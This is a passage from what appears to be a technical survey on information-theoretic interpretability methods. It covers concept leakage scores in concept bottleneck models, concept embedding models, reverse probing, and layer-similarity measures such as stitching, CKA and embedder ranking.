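A soft model could output 0.90 for the wings of one red-winged species and 0.99 for another. Both values round to "red", so the concept accuracy is perfect, but the head can use the difference to tell the species apart, which is called *leakage*. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the activation for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then erases those signs, and the recommendation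 may change for no medical reason.

### Two leakage scores

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by subtracting the information in a true concept from the information in the learned one. Write $\hat c_i$ for the activation of concept $i$ and $c_i$ for its true label. The *concepts-task leakage* score is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; Y) - I(c_i; Y)}{H(Y)}\right)$$

The score is the share of the task label's entropy that the activation removes beyond what the true concept removes. If the activation carries less information about the task than the true concept does, the model has learned the concept poorly, and the score is zero.

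The *interconcept leakage* score does the same for pairs of concepts:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; R(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - R(c_i, c_j)\big), \qquad R(a,b) = \frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

Here $R$ is the information two variables share, relative to their entropies. A model's overall scores are averages over concepts and over pairs. Parisini and colleagues estimate all quantities with KSG, a nearest-neighbour method.

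Their toy task has two yes/no concepts, and the label is "yes" if at least one is present. If the concepts are independent and each is present half the time, the label is "yes" in three cases out of four and has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The label is certain when concept 1 is present, but 1 bit of uncertainty remains when it is absent, because the label then depends on concept 2. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the true value of concept 1 provides 0.311 bits of information about the label, or 38% of the label's entropy.

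Now suppose a model computes these activations:

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Label | Activation 1 | Activation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Rounding the activations always gives the right value for both concepts. But each activation also carries all 0.811 bits of information about the label, which is 0 only when the activation is 0.1, so the concepts-task leakage score is $1 - 0.38 = 0.62$. The activations also share information with each other, although the true concepts are independent. Each activation has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the pair has a joint entropy of 2 bits, so they share 1 bit, and the interconcept score is $1/1.5 = 0.67$.

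Interventions can expose the problem. A head that answers "yes" whenever activation 1 is above 0.25 is always right. If an expert replaces the activations with the true concept values, activation 1 in the second row falls from 0.4 to 0 and the answer becomes wrong. Accuracy drops to 75%, even though the expert made no mistakes.

Parisini and colleagues trained three models on a synthetic version of this task. The hard model's activations for concept 1 were mostly close to 0 or 1. A soft model with $\lambda = 1$ had essentially the same concept accuracy, but its activations also varied with the label and the other concept. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the activations followed the label more closely than the concept. Interventions steadily improved the hard model, but they worked less well the more a model leaked.

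### Testing the scores

They ran larger tests on five datasets. Three are synthetic: a table of numbers, flat shapes (dSprites) and coloured 3D shapes (3dshapes). The other two are CUB, with 112 of its attributes, and HAM10K, a set of skin-lesion images with 18 visual features. They judged the scores against an independent sign of leakage, the *intervention score*. This is the accuracy of a head trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own head when it receives the true concepts. In the example above, it would be 0.25.

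They first looked for pairs of models that accuracy cannot distinguish:

| Dataset | Models | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Soft, $\lambda=5$ / logit, $\lambda=5$ | 99.3% / 99.5% | 99.0% / 99.1% | 0.000 / 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, $\lambda=5$ / logit, $\lambda=0.5$ | 99.3% / 99.2% | 96.5% / 96.5% | 0.000 / 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, $\lambda=0.1$ / soft, $\lambda=0.01$ | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0.000 / 0.674 |

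Both 3dshapes models predicted the concepts and the task perfectly, but one lost two-thirds of its accuracy when it was given the true concepts. In all three pairs, the model that performed worse under interventions had clearly higher leakage scores.

Hard models provide a second check, because rounding their concept activations removes any extra information. Both scores were close to zero for hard models on every dataset, but the older *oracle impurity score* was about as high as for models with substantial leakage. Computing it involves training a small neural network for each pair of concepts to predict one concept's true label from the other's activation, then comparing the result with what the other concept's true label allows. The score also varied a lot when Parisini and colleagues recomputed it for the same model, because new networks are trained each time.

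Finally, they trained soft and logit models with many values of $\lambda$ and correlated each leakage score with the intervention score:

| Dataset | Concepts-task | Interconcept | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Table, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
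| 3dshapes, unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

Concepts-task leakage correlated more strongly with the intervention score than the impurity score did in all eight settings, and its correlation was statistically significant in each. Interconcept leakage correlated more strongly than the impurity score in only five. The correlation for concepts-task leakage was weakest on the medical images, where it accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the intervention score. The models differed mainly in $\lambda$ and the type of activation, so these results do not show that the scores would work as well for comparing very different designs.

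### Where leakage comes from

Parisini and colleagues then used the scores to test four suspected causes:

- *Weak concept supervision.* Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose, but it levelled off above zero. Very high values made training unreliable, and leakage sometimes rose again.
- *Activations that can hold too much.* Logit models leaked more than soft ones even at their best setting, because a number without limits has more room for hidden distinctions than a yes/no concept needs.
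- *Missing concepts.* When the researchers removed some of the concepts, a head trained on the true values of the rest was right only 66–84% of the time. Soft models trained on the reduced sets leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- *A head that is too simple.* A linear head cannot compute some functions of the concepts, so the encoder computes them and stores the results in the activations. Leakage was higher in 7 of 9 comparisons.

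They therefore recommend training several heads on the true concepts before building the full model. If even a flexible head does badly, the concept set is incomplete, and stronger supervision will probably not prevent leakage. If only the linear head does badly, a more flexible one may help.

### What the scores can miss

The subtraction in the concepts-task score is not the same as conditional mutual information. By the chain rule,

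$$I(\hat c_i; Y \mid c_i) = I(\hat c_i; Y) - I(c_i; Y) + I(c_i; Y \mid \hat c_i)$$

The last term is the task information that the true concept has and the activation lacks. A model can therefore lose some of a concept, replace it with something else, and still score zero for leakage. In the OR task, a model whose activation 1 gave the value of concept 2, and whose activation 2 gave the value of concept 1, would score zero for both kinds of leakage. Its concept accuracy would be only 50%, so the leakage scores need to be read together with accuracy.

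Averaging over single concepts also misses information that several activations carry jointly. For example, two activations could each encode one of the two coin tosses from the earlier example, where only the pair reveals the label. Both scores would be zero, but the head could still predict the label from the two activations together.

Errors in the concept labels cause the opposite problem. Suppose the task label depends only on whether a bird's wings are really red, which is true half the time, and annotators get the colour wrong in 10% of photographs. The annotators' labels then carry 0.531 bits about the task label. A model that encodes the real colour carries 1 bit, so its leakage score is 0.47, even though it has learned exactly the intended concept.

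The scores also measure only information that passes through the activations. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for ECBM. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its activations don't need to hold extra information.

Other tests catch some of these cases. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's task accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. This is easy to interpret, but it is zero in the OR example because the true concepts already allow perfect accuracy. If only concept 1 had labels, the best possible accuracy would be 75%, and a model that was always right would have a leakage of 25 points. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept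 labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about the images, and retrains the model. If the model still predicts the task well, it must be sending task information through the concept layer. This tests how easily a design can leak rather than how much a particular trained model does.

Concepts-task leakage has nevertheless become a common measure. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses it to compare models, and *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies both scores to a model that diagnoses a lung condition. The concepts-task scores in that study were similar, so the conclusion that the new model leaked less depends on the interconcept score. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a version of the concepts-task score to the training objective, using a smooth kernel estimate. This version squares the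 difference instead of setting negative values to zero, so it also penalises a model for losing information that the true concept has. Some papers still use the impurity score, including *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which reports less leakage after limiting how much information the concepts carry about the input. That result would be more convincing with a second measure, given how the impurity score behaved on hard models.

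### Concept embedding models

When the named concepts are incomplete, a hard or soft model has to give up either accuracy or clean concepts. In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed *concept embedding models*, which represent each concept by a vector, for example of 16 numbers, instead of a single activation. For each input and concept $i$, the model computes one vector for "present", $\mathbf u_i$, and one for "absent", $\mathbf v_i$. From these it predicts a probability $p_i$ that the concept is present, and it passes the head a mixture:

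$$p_i\,\mathbf u_i + (1-p_i)\,\mathbf v_i$$

To intervene, an expert sets $p_i$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Training includes random interventions so that the model learns to respond to them.

The training objective compares only $p_i$ with the concept label, so the vectors can also hold anything else that helps with the task. One of the 2022 experiments shows that they do. Its inputs encode two random arrows on a plane, and the task is to decide whether the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. The two concepts are which side of a fixed line each arrow points to. Two arrows on the same side are within 90 degrees of each other three-quarters of the time, so a model that uses only the true concepts can be at most 75% accurate. Concept embedding models beat models with single activations by up to 45 points, which implies an accuracy of about 95%, since guessing gives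 50%. At least 20 points must therefore come from information other than the two concepts.

The leakage scores are hard to apply to these vectors. The bias in a mutual information estimate depends on the number of entries, so subtracting an estimate for a one-number concept from an estimate for a 16-number vector could produce a difference from the bias alone. Parisini and colleagues compared vectors of the same size across models, without subtracting estimates. Models whose vectors carried more information about the task had higher task accuracy, but concept accuracy showed no such relationship. Raising $\lambda$ made each vector more informative about its own concept but also about the other concepts, whereas more supervision usually reduced leakage in ordinary concept bottleneck models.

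They also found that a concept embedding model can respond well to interventions because of leaked task information. Interventions during training always select the vector that matches the true concept, so the model can learn to put more task information into that vector than into the other. Correcting a concept then improves the task prediction because it selects the more informative vector, whatever the concept means. They call this *alignment leakage* and found it on the table data and CUB, but not on the other three datasets. Good performance under intervention is therefore weak evidence against leakage in these models.

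### Plotting information about the input and the task

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a plot called the *information plane* to explain why their models were more accurate. Its axes show the estimated information that the concept layer carries about the input and about the task label, and each point is a stage of training. Models with concept vectors gained both kinds of information throughout training. Models with single activations tended to lose information about the input as they learned the task, and the researchers saw this loss as a reason for those models' lower accuracy.

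In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) reported the same contrast for models that learn their own concepts without labels. They also compared reconstruction errors for the three kinds of model that rebuild their input from their concepts. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, their vector-based model had an error of 0.51, against 0.81 for the next best. These errors support their claim about the input better than the plot does, because they don't depend on assumed noise.

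The plots share the difficulties behind the earlier dispute over compression, and comparing layers of different sizes adds more. On CUB, the 2022 study compared 112 activations with 112 vectors of 16 entries, or 1,792 numbers. The researchers noted that their kernel estimate grows with the number of entries. To compensate, they added noise with a variance of one-hundredth of that number (1.12 for the small layer and 17.92 for the large one), but this does not guarantee that the two estimates are comparable. The small layer's activations are also probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, while the vector entries can keep growing during training and increasingly stand out from the noise. As the probabilities approach 0 and 1, inputs cluster together and the estimate can fall, much as it did for tanh neurons. The contrast in the plots could therefore come partly from the range of the numbers.

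Plotting information about concepts instead of the task raises a separate problem because concepts can overlap. The kernel method splits the data into one group per label, but a bird can have both red wings and a black beak. The 2022 study therefore averaged the information about each concept. A layer that reveals two balanced binary concepts carries 2 bits about them jointly if they are independent and 1 bit if they are always identical, but the average is 1 bit in both cases.

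A more recent plot contains values that are impossible. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptM3oE*, classified brain tumours into four types from microscope slides. The label can have at most 2 bits of entropy, or 1.39 nats, but they reported that their concept vectors carried 12.3 to 14.2 nats about it. The cause is probably their estimator, which fits a single Gaussian to all the vectors together and another to each class. If the classes lie far apart, a single Gaussian has to spread across the gaps and its entropy is much too high. For example, take two equally common classes whose means are 20 standard deviations apart in one entry. The label has 1 bit of entropy, but the formula gives

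$$\tfrac12 \log_2 (1 + 10^2) = 3.33 \text{ bits}$$

Computing the entropy of the Gaussian mixture, as Gibson and colleagues did for their task vectors, would avoid this error. The small sample raises the estimate further because, with about 200 slides and up to 20 dimensions, a rare class can appear to have almost no variance in some directions, which lowers its entropy.

Wang and colleagues' conclusions from the plot are therefore uncertain. They report that single activations carried 70–95% less information about the tumour type than the vectors, and none for the first 64 rounds of training. However, their method sets a layer's entropy to zero when the logarithm of its covariance determinant is not positive. This can easily happen with probabilities, whose variance is at most 0.25, and may explain the zeros. For the vector models only, they removed every point at which either quantity failed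 to rise, so those curves could not have shown a decline. Their classification results are better evidence that the single activations did worse. The single-activation models had macro-F1 scores (an accuracy measure averaged over the four types) of about 0.4, compared with about 0.75 for the vector models.

### Whether richer concept vectors are a benefit

Researchers disagree about what a rise in these plots means. De Santis and colleagues consider a model better when its concepts retain more information about the input and the label. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that richer vectors tend to leak more, which may make concept embedding models less interpretable than ordinary bottleneck models. It proposes that a concept's representation should be *minimal* as well as *sufficient*, containing all the information about the concept and nothing else.

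The same result can be interpreted as a sign of interpretability or of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a concept embedding model on a quarter of CUB's attributes, then used its vectors to predict the rest. Linear classifiers were right 94.3% of the time with these vectors, compared with 91.8% with those from a model that adds unlabelled entries to its concept layer. The researchers took this as a sign that the embedding model's vectors were more interpretable. Under Parisini and colleagues' definitions, it may be interconcept leakage, at least where the vectors reveal more about the other attributes than the true concepts would.

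*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a position in between. It argues that leaked task information can be useful if the concepts are incomplete and the leakage is well controlled, but that information about one concept in the representation of another is always undesirable. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that forcing all predictions through the named concepts can greatly reduce accuracy.

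Whether extra information in the concept vectors is a benefit depends on what the user needs from the concepts. Someone who wants an accurate classifier that also reports some concepts loses little if the vectors hold more than those concepts. A doctor who has to be able to trace a diagnosis to the listed findings, and correct it by changing one of them, needs vectors that hold only concept information. An information plot cannot distinguish useful detail from leakage, because both move a model up and to the right. Developers who want the extra accuracy could put the unnamed information in a separate channel and report how much accuracy depends on it, which would at least keep that information out of the concept values.

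### Reverse probing

The methods so far start from a concept and ask what its representation contains. *Reverse probing* starts from the whole representation and asks how much of it a list of named concepts can account for. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, developed it for image networks trained without labels. It has four steps:

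1. Compute the vectors for a set of images and sort them into $K$ clusters of nearby vectors.
2. Describe each image by a list of named concepts, such as objects, scenes, materials and textures.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict an image's cluster from its list of concepts.
4. Subtract the classifier's cross-entropy on new images from the entropy of the clusters.

As with an ordinary probe, the result is a lower bound, in this case on the information that the clusters and concepts share. The remaining cross-entropy measures what the linear classifier could not predict about the clusters. It may reflect concepts missing from the list, arbitrary divisions between clusters, or relationships that a linear classifier cannot represent.

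Reverse probing can detect combinations of concepts that ordinary probes miss. Suppose a network sorts images into four equally common clusters at the corners of a square, with red squares and red circles on one diagonal and blue squares and blue circles on the other. As in the exclusive-or example, a linear probe for colour then extracts no information. But colour and shape together determine the cluster, so the reverse probe accounts for all 2 bits. Laina and colleagues would say that the network has discovered "red square" without representing "red" by itself. The reverse probe would fail in a similar way if one cluster contained the red squares and blue circles and a second contained everything else. A linear classifier could not then predict the cluster from the two attributes, so the estimate would be zero.

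The tests used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with $K = 1{,}000$ clusters. Scores are normalised mutual information on a scale up to 100. The measured information rises with the number of clusters, so all networks in a comparison need the same $K$. Among ResNet-50 networks, the best one trained without labels scored about 71, and one trained on the ImageNet categories scored 83. The ranking was broadly similar to that from ordinary linear probes, with some large exceptions. For example, DINO and PCL-v2 both scored about 69, but linear probes for the ImageNet categories were right 75% of the time with DINO and 68% with PCL-v2.

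The method can also separate task content from other content by starting with the task labels and adding concepts. MoCo-v1, an early network, scored 47.7 with only the ImageNet categories as input, and adding either scenes or materials raised the score by about 2.9 points. The later MoCo-v3 started at 67.7 and gained only 0.3 and 0.2 points. So the newer network's clusters followed the ImageNet categories more closely and depended less on the setting, even though its training never used those categories.

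Adding concepts can also identify a previously unexplained difference between clusters. In the network MoCo-v2, the category "French horn" described two clusters equally well. The classifier could tell them apart only after the researchers added concepts such as "person" and "human hand", because one cluster contained people playing the instrument. Most of the added concepts were labelled by automatic classifiers rather than human annotators, which makes long lists practical. But these classifiers can make mistakes. If one labels any large blue area "water", the score will indicate that the network represents water when its clusters reflect only colour.

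## Following information across layers, training and models

A single measurement describes one layer of one trained model. Repeating it at every layer, or at many stages of training, gives a *profile* that shows where or when a label becomes easy to extract.

### Drawing a profile

For a layer profile, a researcher trains a separate probe on each layer's vectors, taken at the same positions, and plots the estimates against depth. For a profile over training, the researcher does the same with *checkpoints*, copies of the model that its developers saved along the way, and plots the estimates against the training step. Four things have to stay the same along the curve:

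- *Labels.* An error in estimating the label entropy then shifts the whole curve without changing its shape.
- *Probe family.* A deeper probe can flatten a layer profile, because it does some of the work that later layers would have done.
- *Data.* With the same examples in the same folds, the researcher can compute confidence intervals from the difference on each example.
- *Dimension.* A linear probe for 16 tags has about 12,300 weights if the vectors have 768 entries and 65,600 if they have 4,096, so it overfits more easily on the longer vectors. The layers of one transformer usually have the same width, but models of different sizes do not.

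The total information in a whole layer cannot rise with depth, so when measured information rises from layer to layer, the network has usually made existing information more usable. A single token's vector can also gain total information, because attention brings in information from other positions. This limit on whole layers does not apply across training, where information about a label can rise or fall, because the network does not compute a later checkpoint's vectors from an earlier one's.

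Checkpoints should be closest together early on, when models change fastest. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* follows 12 concepts through 19 checkpoints of two models from Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. The checkpoints run from step 1 to step 143,000, each about twice as far into training as the one before. Probe selectivity usually rose steadily. The sensitivity of the training loss to a concept's directions mostly peaked at or before the steepest part of that rise, and for some concepts it peaked again later. Training may therefore still be acting on a concept when its probe curve is flat.

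### How the training objective shapes the layers

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019), Voita and colleagues compared how information changes across layers under different training objectives. They trained the same architecture, on the same data and from the same initial weights, separately to translate English sentences, to predict the next token, and to fill in hidden tokens as BERT does. At each layer they collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens, clustered them, and estimated the mutual information between a vector's cluster and the token at its position.

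In the next-token model, information about the current token fell from the bottom layer to the top, while information about the next token rose. Current-token information fell much less in the translation model, probably because the part of the model that produces the translation still needs information about the word it is translating. In the hidden-token model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

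Voita and colleagues suggested that the recovered information came from other tokens in the sentence. But it may have been in the vector all along, since clusters reflect only the largest differences between vectors. The patterns held for several dataset sizes and initial weights. Most large language models are now trained to predict the next token, so the result suggests that probing only their last layer could miss properties of the current word.

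### Splitting the variation among labels

A profile for one label does not show what else the vectors encode. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, started from the variation among a model's vectors and measured how much of it several labels account for. The labels are the token itself ($C_1$), the pair of neighbouring tokens it belongs to ($C_2$) and the triple ($C_3$). Each label contains the one before, so the entropy of the vectors splits into four parts:

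$$H(Z) = I(Z;C_1) + I(Z;C_2 \mid C_1) + I(Z;C_3 \mid C_2) + H(Z \mid C_3)$$

Suppose the entropy is 5 bits, and it falls to 3.5 bits when the token is known, 2.5 when the pair is and 2 when the triple is. The token then accounts for 30% of the variation, the pair for another 20% and the triple for another 10%, which leaves 40% unexplained.

Exact vectors have no useful finite entropy, so Conklin uses an approximation called *soft entropy*:

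1. Scale every vector to length 1.
2. Draw 50 random points on the sphere that contains the scaled vectors.
3. For each vector, multiply its cosine similarity to each point by 100, and turn the results into probabilities with a softmax.
4. Average the probabilities over all vectors and compute the entropy of the average.

This needs little memory and works on models with billions of parameters. The entropy cannot exceed $\log_2 50$, or 5.64 bits. Rare labels cause a bias like the one in binning. If a triple occurs only once, its single vector has probabilities concentrated on a few points, so the triple seems informative even if it has no effect on the vector. The thesis also weights all labels equally, whereas mutual information weights them by frequency, so rare labels have more influence here. Shuffling the labels would show how much of each share comes from this bias.

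Conklin applied the method to five training runs of BERT, using 256,000 Wikipedia sentences. Over roughly the first 100,000 of 2 million training steps, the vectors came to group by token. For the rest of training, the vectors for different tokens overlapped more, while pairs and triples of tokens became easier to tell apart. Five runs of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters followed a similar course, but the unexplained share of the variation also spiked briefly to about 75% very early in training. BERT's published checkpoints are 20,000 steps apart, so a similar spike could have been missed.

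Comparing models of different sizes was harder, because the entropy of a layer rose with its width. Some of that rise comes from the estimator. The cosine between a vector and a random point is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, where $d$ is the number of entries. Multiplied by 100, this is 8.8 for the smallest Pythia model, which has 128 entries, and 1.4 for the largest, which has 5,120. The softmax therefore spreads each of the large model's vectors over many more points, whatever the model has learned. To make the sizes comparable, Conklin cut all vectors into pieces of 32 entries and averaged the results. The largest model's entropy was then close to the smallest's, and in larger models context accounted for a greater share of the variation and the token for a smaller share.

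A follow-up, *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), instead adjusts the softmax for each width. It measures information about the preceding and following text, averaged over layers. In OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, both rose early in training. Information about the preceding text then fell, which Conklin and colleagues interpret as compression. As in the earlier dispute about compression, such a fall shows that vectors are clustering, not that a deterministic network has lost information.

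Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models. The ratio of information about the next token to information about the current one had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average benchmark scores, and information about which of two responses people preferred had a correlation of 0.76. They treat a ratio of 1 as the best possible, citing the data-processing inequality, but that limit holds only if the input label covers all the text the vector depends on. A vector also depends on earlier tokens, so it could carry more information about the next token than about the current one.

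### Two models with the same number of bits

Suppose two models each determine a balanced yes/no label for 80% of inputs and give no information about the other 20%. Each carries 0.8 bits. If both fail on the same inputs, having the second model's vector as well as the first's adds nothing. If they fail on different inputs, the two vectors together always determine the label, so each model adds 0.2 bits to the other:

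$$I(Z_B;Y \mid Z_A) = H(Y \mid Z_A) - H(Y \mid Z_A, Z_B) = 0.2 - 0$$

Comparing the two amounts cannot distinguish these cases. By the chain rule for mutual information,

$$I(Z_B;Y) - I(Z_A;Y) = I(Z_B;Y \mid Z_A) - I(Z_A;Y \mid Z_B)$$

The difference between the amounts of information in two models equals what the first adds to the second minus what the second adds to the first. It is zero whenever both add the same amount, whether that is nothing or 0.2 bits.

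Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, therefore define similarity with a two-way test. Two representations are *functionally similar* for a task if neither adds anything to the other:

$$I(Z_B;Y \mid Z_A) = I(Z_A;Y \mid Z_B) = 0$$

This test is too easy to pass when it uses total information. If both networks give every input a distinct vector, both terms are zero for any label that the input determines. Almudévar and Ortega therefore also state the test in terms of usable information, which makes the result depend on a predictive family. One can run this version with conditional probing, using each model's vectors in turn as the baseline.

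### What stitching measures

*Stitching* is a more common way to compare two networks. A researcher runs an input through the first layers of model A, uses a map called the *stitcher* to convert the resulting vector into one that model B might have produced, and feeds it into B's remaining layers. Only the stitcher is trained. If the combined network predicts the task label well, A's vector contains the information that B's later layers need to predict it.

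Almudévar and Ortega prove that the stitching loss is a form of conditional usable information. Let $h_B$ be the fixed later layers of B and $s$ a stitcher from a permitted set $\mathcal{S}$. Then

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_B \to Y \mid Z_A) = \max\Big(0,\; \inf_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \text{CE}\big(h_B(s(Z_A))\big) - \text{CE}\big(h_B(Z_B)\big)\Big)$$

The predictive family $\mathcal{V}$ contains $h_B$ applied to B's own vector and $h_B$ applied to any stitched vector. Someone with only A's vector has to use the best stitcher, while someone with both vectors can use whichever route has the lower loss. The usable information that B's vector adds to A's is therefore the extra loss from stitching, or zero if stitching does at least as well. If $h_B$ has a loss of 0.5 bits on B's own vectors and 0.7 bits on stitched ones, B's vector adds 0.2 usable bits.

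However, no predictor in this family can combine the two vectors, which limits what stitching can detect. For the two models that fail on different inputs, a stitcher can convert A's vectors for "yes", "no" and "unsure" into B's vectors for the same answers. The stitched network then has a loss of 0.2 bits, the same as B's, and stitching from B to A works equally well. The measured difference is zero in both directions, although each model adds 0.2 bits to the other. Perfect stitching therefore shows that A carries at least as much information about the task as B, but not that it is the same information. This contradicts Almudévar and Ortega's claim that, with an optimal $h_B$, perfect stitching is equivalent to A holding all of B's information about the task. To find out whether two models fail on the same inputs, a researcher needs a probe that reads both vectors.

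Stitching can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. If A's vector identifies a bird's species and B's contains only its wing colour, a stitcher can compute B's vector from A's but cannot recover the species from B's. Within one network, stitching an early layer into a later one always works if the stitcher can imitate the layers in between, but the reverse may fail. Almudévar and Ortega therefore calculate a score in both directions and keep the lower one. Each score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiving network's accuracy on its own vectors, so accuracies of 72% and 90% give a score of 0.8. The score does not correct for guessing, so a useless stitcher that is right half the time on a balanced yes/no label would still score 0.56 with the same receiving network.

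The set of permitted stitchers matters as much as the choice of probe. A deep enough stitcher could classify the input on its own and then produce any B vector that leads to the right answer, so success would show only that the label can somehow be recovered from A's vector. A stitcher limited to rotations may fail even when the two models' vectors differ only in scale.

### From coarse tasks to the whole input

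If two representations are functionally similar for a detailed task, they are also similar for any coarser version of it. A bird's family, for example, is a function $g$ of its species, and processing a label cannot create information about it:

$$I(Z_B; g(Y) \mid Z_A) \le I(Z_B; Y \mid Z_A) = 0$$

The reverse does not hold, since two models could agree on the family but distinguish different species within it. The most detailed task is reconstructing the whole input. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations *representationally similar* if they contain the same information about the input, which makes them functionally similar for every task that the input determines. The same hierarchy holds for usable information if the predictive family is flexible enough, for example if it can apply $g$ to its own predictions.

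To measure representational similarity, they predict one model's vectors from the other's and calculate the share of variance explained:

$$S(Z_A \to Z_B) = 1 - \frac{\inf_{\psi \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Z_B - \psi(Z_A)\rVert^2}{\text{Var}(Z_B)}$$

This is $R^2$, a special case of usable information. The score is again the lower of the values for the two directions. Enlarging the family of allowed transformations can never reduce it. For example, suppose each representation is a single number with an average of zero, and B's is always twice A's. If the family allows only a change of sign, A explains 75% of B's variance, but B explains none of A's, so the score is 0. If the family also allows scaling, the score is 1.

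### Results from 12,459 pairs of layers

Almudévar and Ortega tested these ideas on 58 image classifiers with 14 architectures, trained on six datasets ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers, using stitchers that could rotate a vector, rotate and scale it, or apply any linear map with a constant added.

Many pairs had similar stitching scores in both directions, probably because neighbouring layers are nearly identical, but many others scored much higher in one direction. As the theory requires, allowing more maps raised the representational score for every pair. On the CIFAR-100 dataset, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups, nearly every pair had a higher stitching score for the groups than for the classes. This fits the hierarchy, though guessing also succeeds more often with 20 options than with 100.

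Almost all pairs with representational scores close to 1 also had stitching scores above 0.95, but many pairs with low representational scores had high stitching scores too. Two networks can support the same predictions while differing in everything the task does not need, so a low representational score is poor evidence that they solve the task differently.

The experiment also helps to interpret three standard measures that need no trained map. CKA compares how similar each pair of inputs looks to one model and to the other. RSA does the same with the rank order of the distances between inputs. SVCCA keeps each model's main directions of variation and looks for correlations between them. Almudévar and Ortega compared the three with their own score for rotation and scaling:

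| Measure | $R^2$ with the representational score |
|---|---|
| CKA | 0.94 |
| RSA | 0.91 |
| SVCCA | 0.65 |

They suggest that SVCCA agreed less because it discards the smaller directions of variation, which a trained map can still use. CKA and RSA can therefore serve as quick substitutes for measuring this version of usable information, at least in networks like these. Neither method uses labels, so they can't replace a measurement of information about a particular label.

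The evidence all comes from supervised vision models, none of them transformers. Fully connected networks were compared only with each other, and so were convolutional ones. The results for CKA, RSA and SVCCA come from the fully connected networks alone. Whether they hold for language models is an open question.

### Ranking models without labels

*Embedders* are models that turn texts or molecules into vectors. Someone choosing among dozens of them may have no labels for the tasks they will be used for. *When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?* (Darrin, Formont and colleagues, 2024) ranks embedders by how well each one predicts the others.

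The idea goes back to work by David Blackwell in the early 1950s. If someone can simulate embedder V's output from embedder U's, then the best classifier on U makes no more errors than the best classifier on V on every classification task. This is because a classifier on U can simulate V's vector and apply V's best classifier to it. When the simulation is imperfect, Lucien Le Cam's *deficiency* measures the smallest possible simulation error, which limits how much worse U can be than V on any task.

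Deficiency is very hard to estimate, so Darrin and colleagues replace it with *information sufficiency*:

$$I_S(U \to V) = \hat h(V) - \hat h(V \mid U)$$

Information sufficiency is the average log loss of a mixture of Gaussians fitted to V's vectors, minus the loss when the mixture can depend on U's vector. It is usable information with V's vector in place of the label and Gaussian mixtures as the predictive family. Unlike deficiency, it gives no guarantee about errors on later tasks. An embedder's score is the median of its information sufficiency for predicting each of the other embedders.

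They scored 34 text embedders and compared the resulting ranking with published results on 56 tasks. The rank correlation with average performance was 0.90. For individual types of task, it ranged from 0.78 for reordering search results to 0.89 for retrieving documents. They also scored molecule embedders on 250,000 compounds and compared the scores with performance on 31 tasks, such as predicting toxicity. The correlation was 0.94, but it was below 0.8 for tasks about how the body excretes a drug, which none of the models predicted well.

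The molecular test included an untrained network. Some trained models scored below it, and all of those also did worse than it on the tasks. Of the models that scored above it, all but one did better on the tasks.

The pairwise values also show which models resemble each other. Embedders built from large language models formed one group, and those built from BERT formed another.

The score depends on which models are in the pool, as Darrin and colleagues acknowledge. If more than half of the pool is near-copies of one model, each copy's median reflects how well it predicts another copy. An embedder's score also doesn't count information that the others lack, even if a later task needs it. The score is therefore most useful for deciding which models to try first.

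### Relations between tasks

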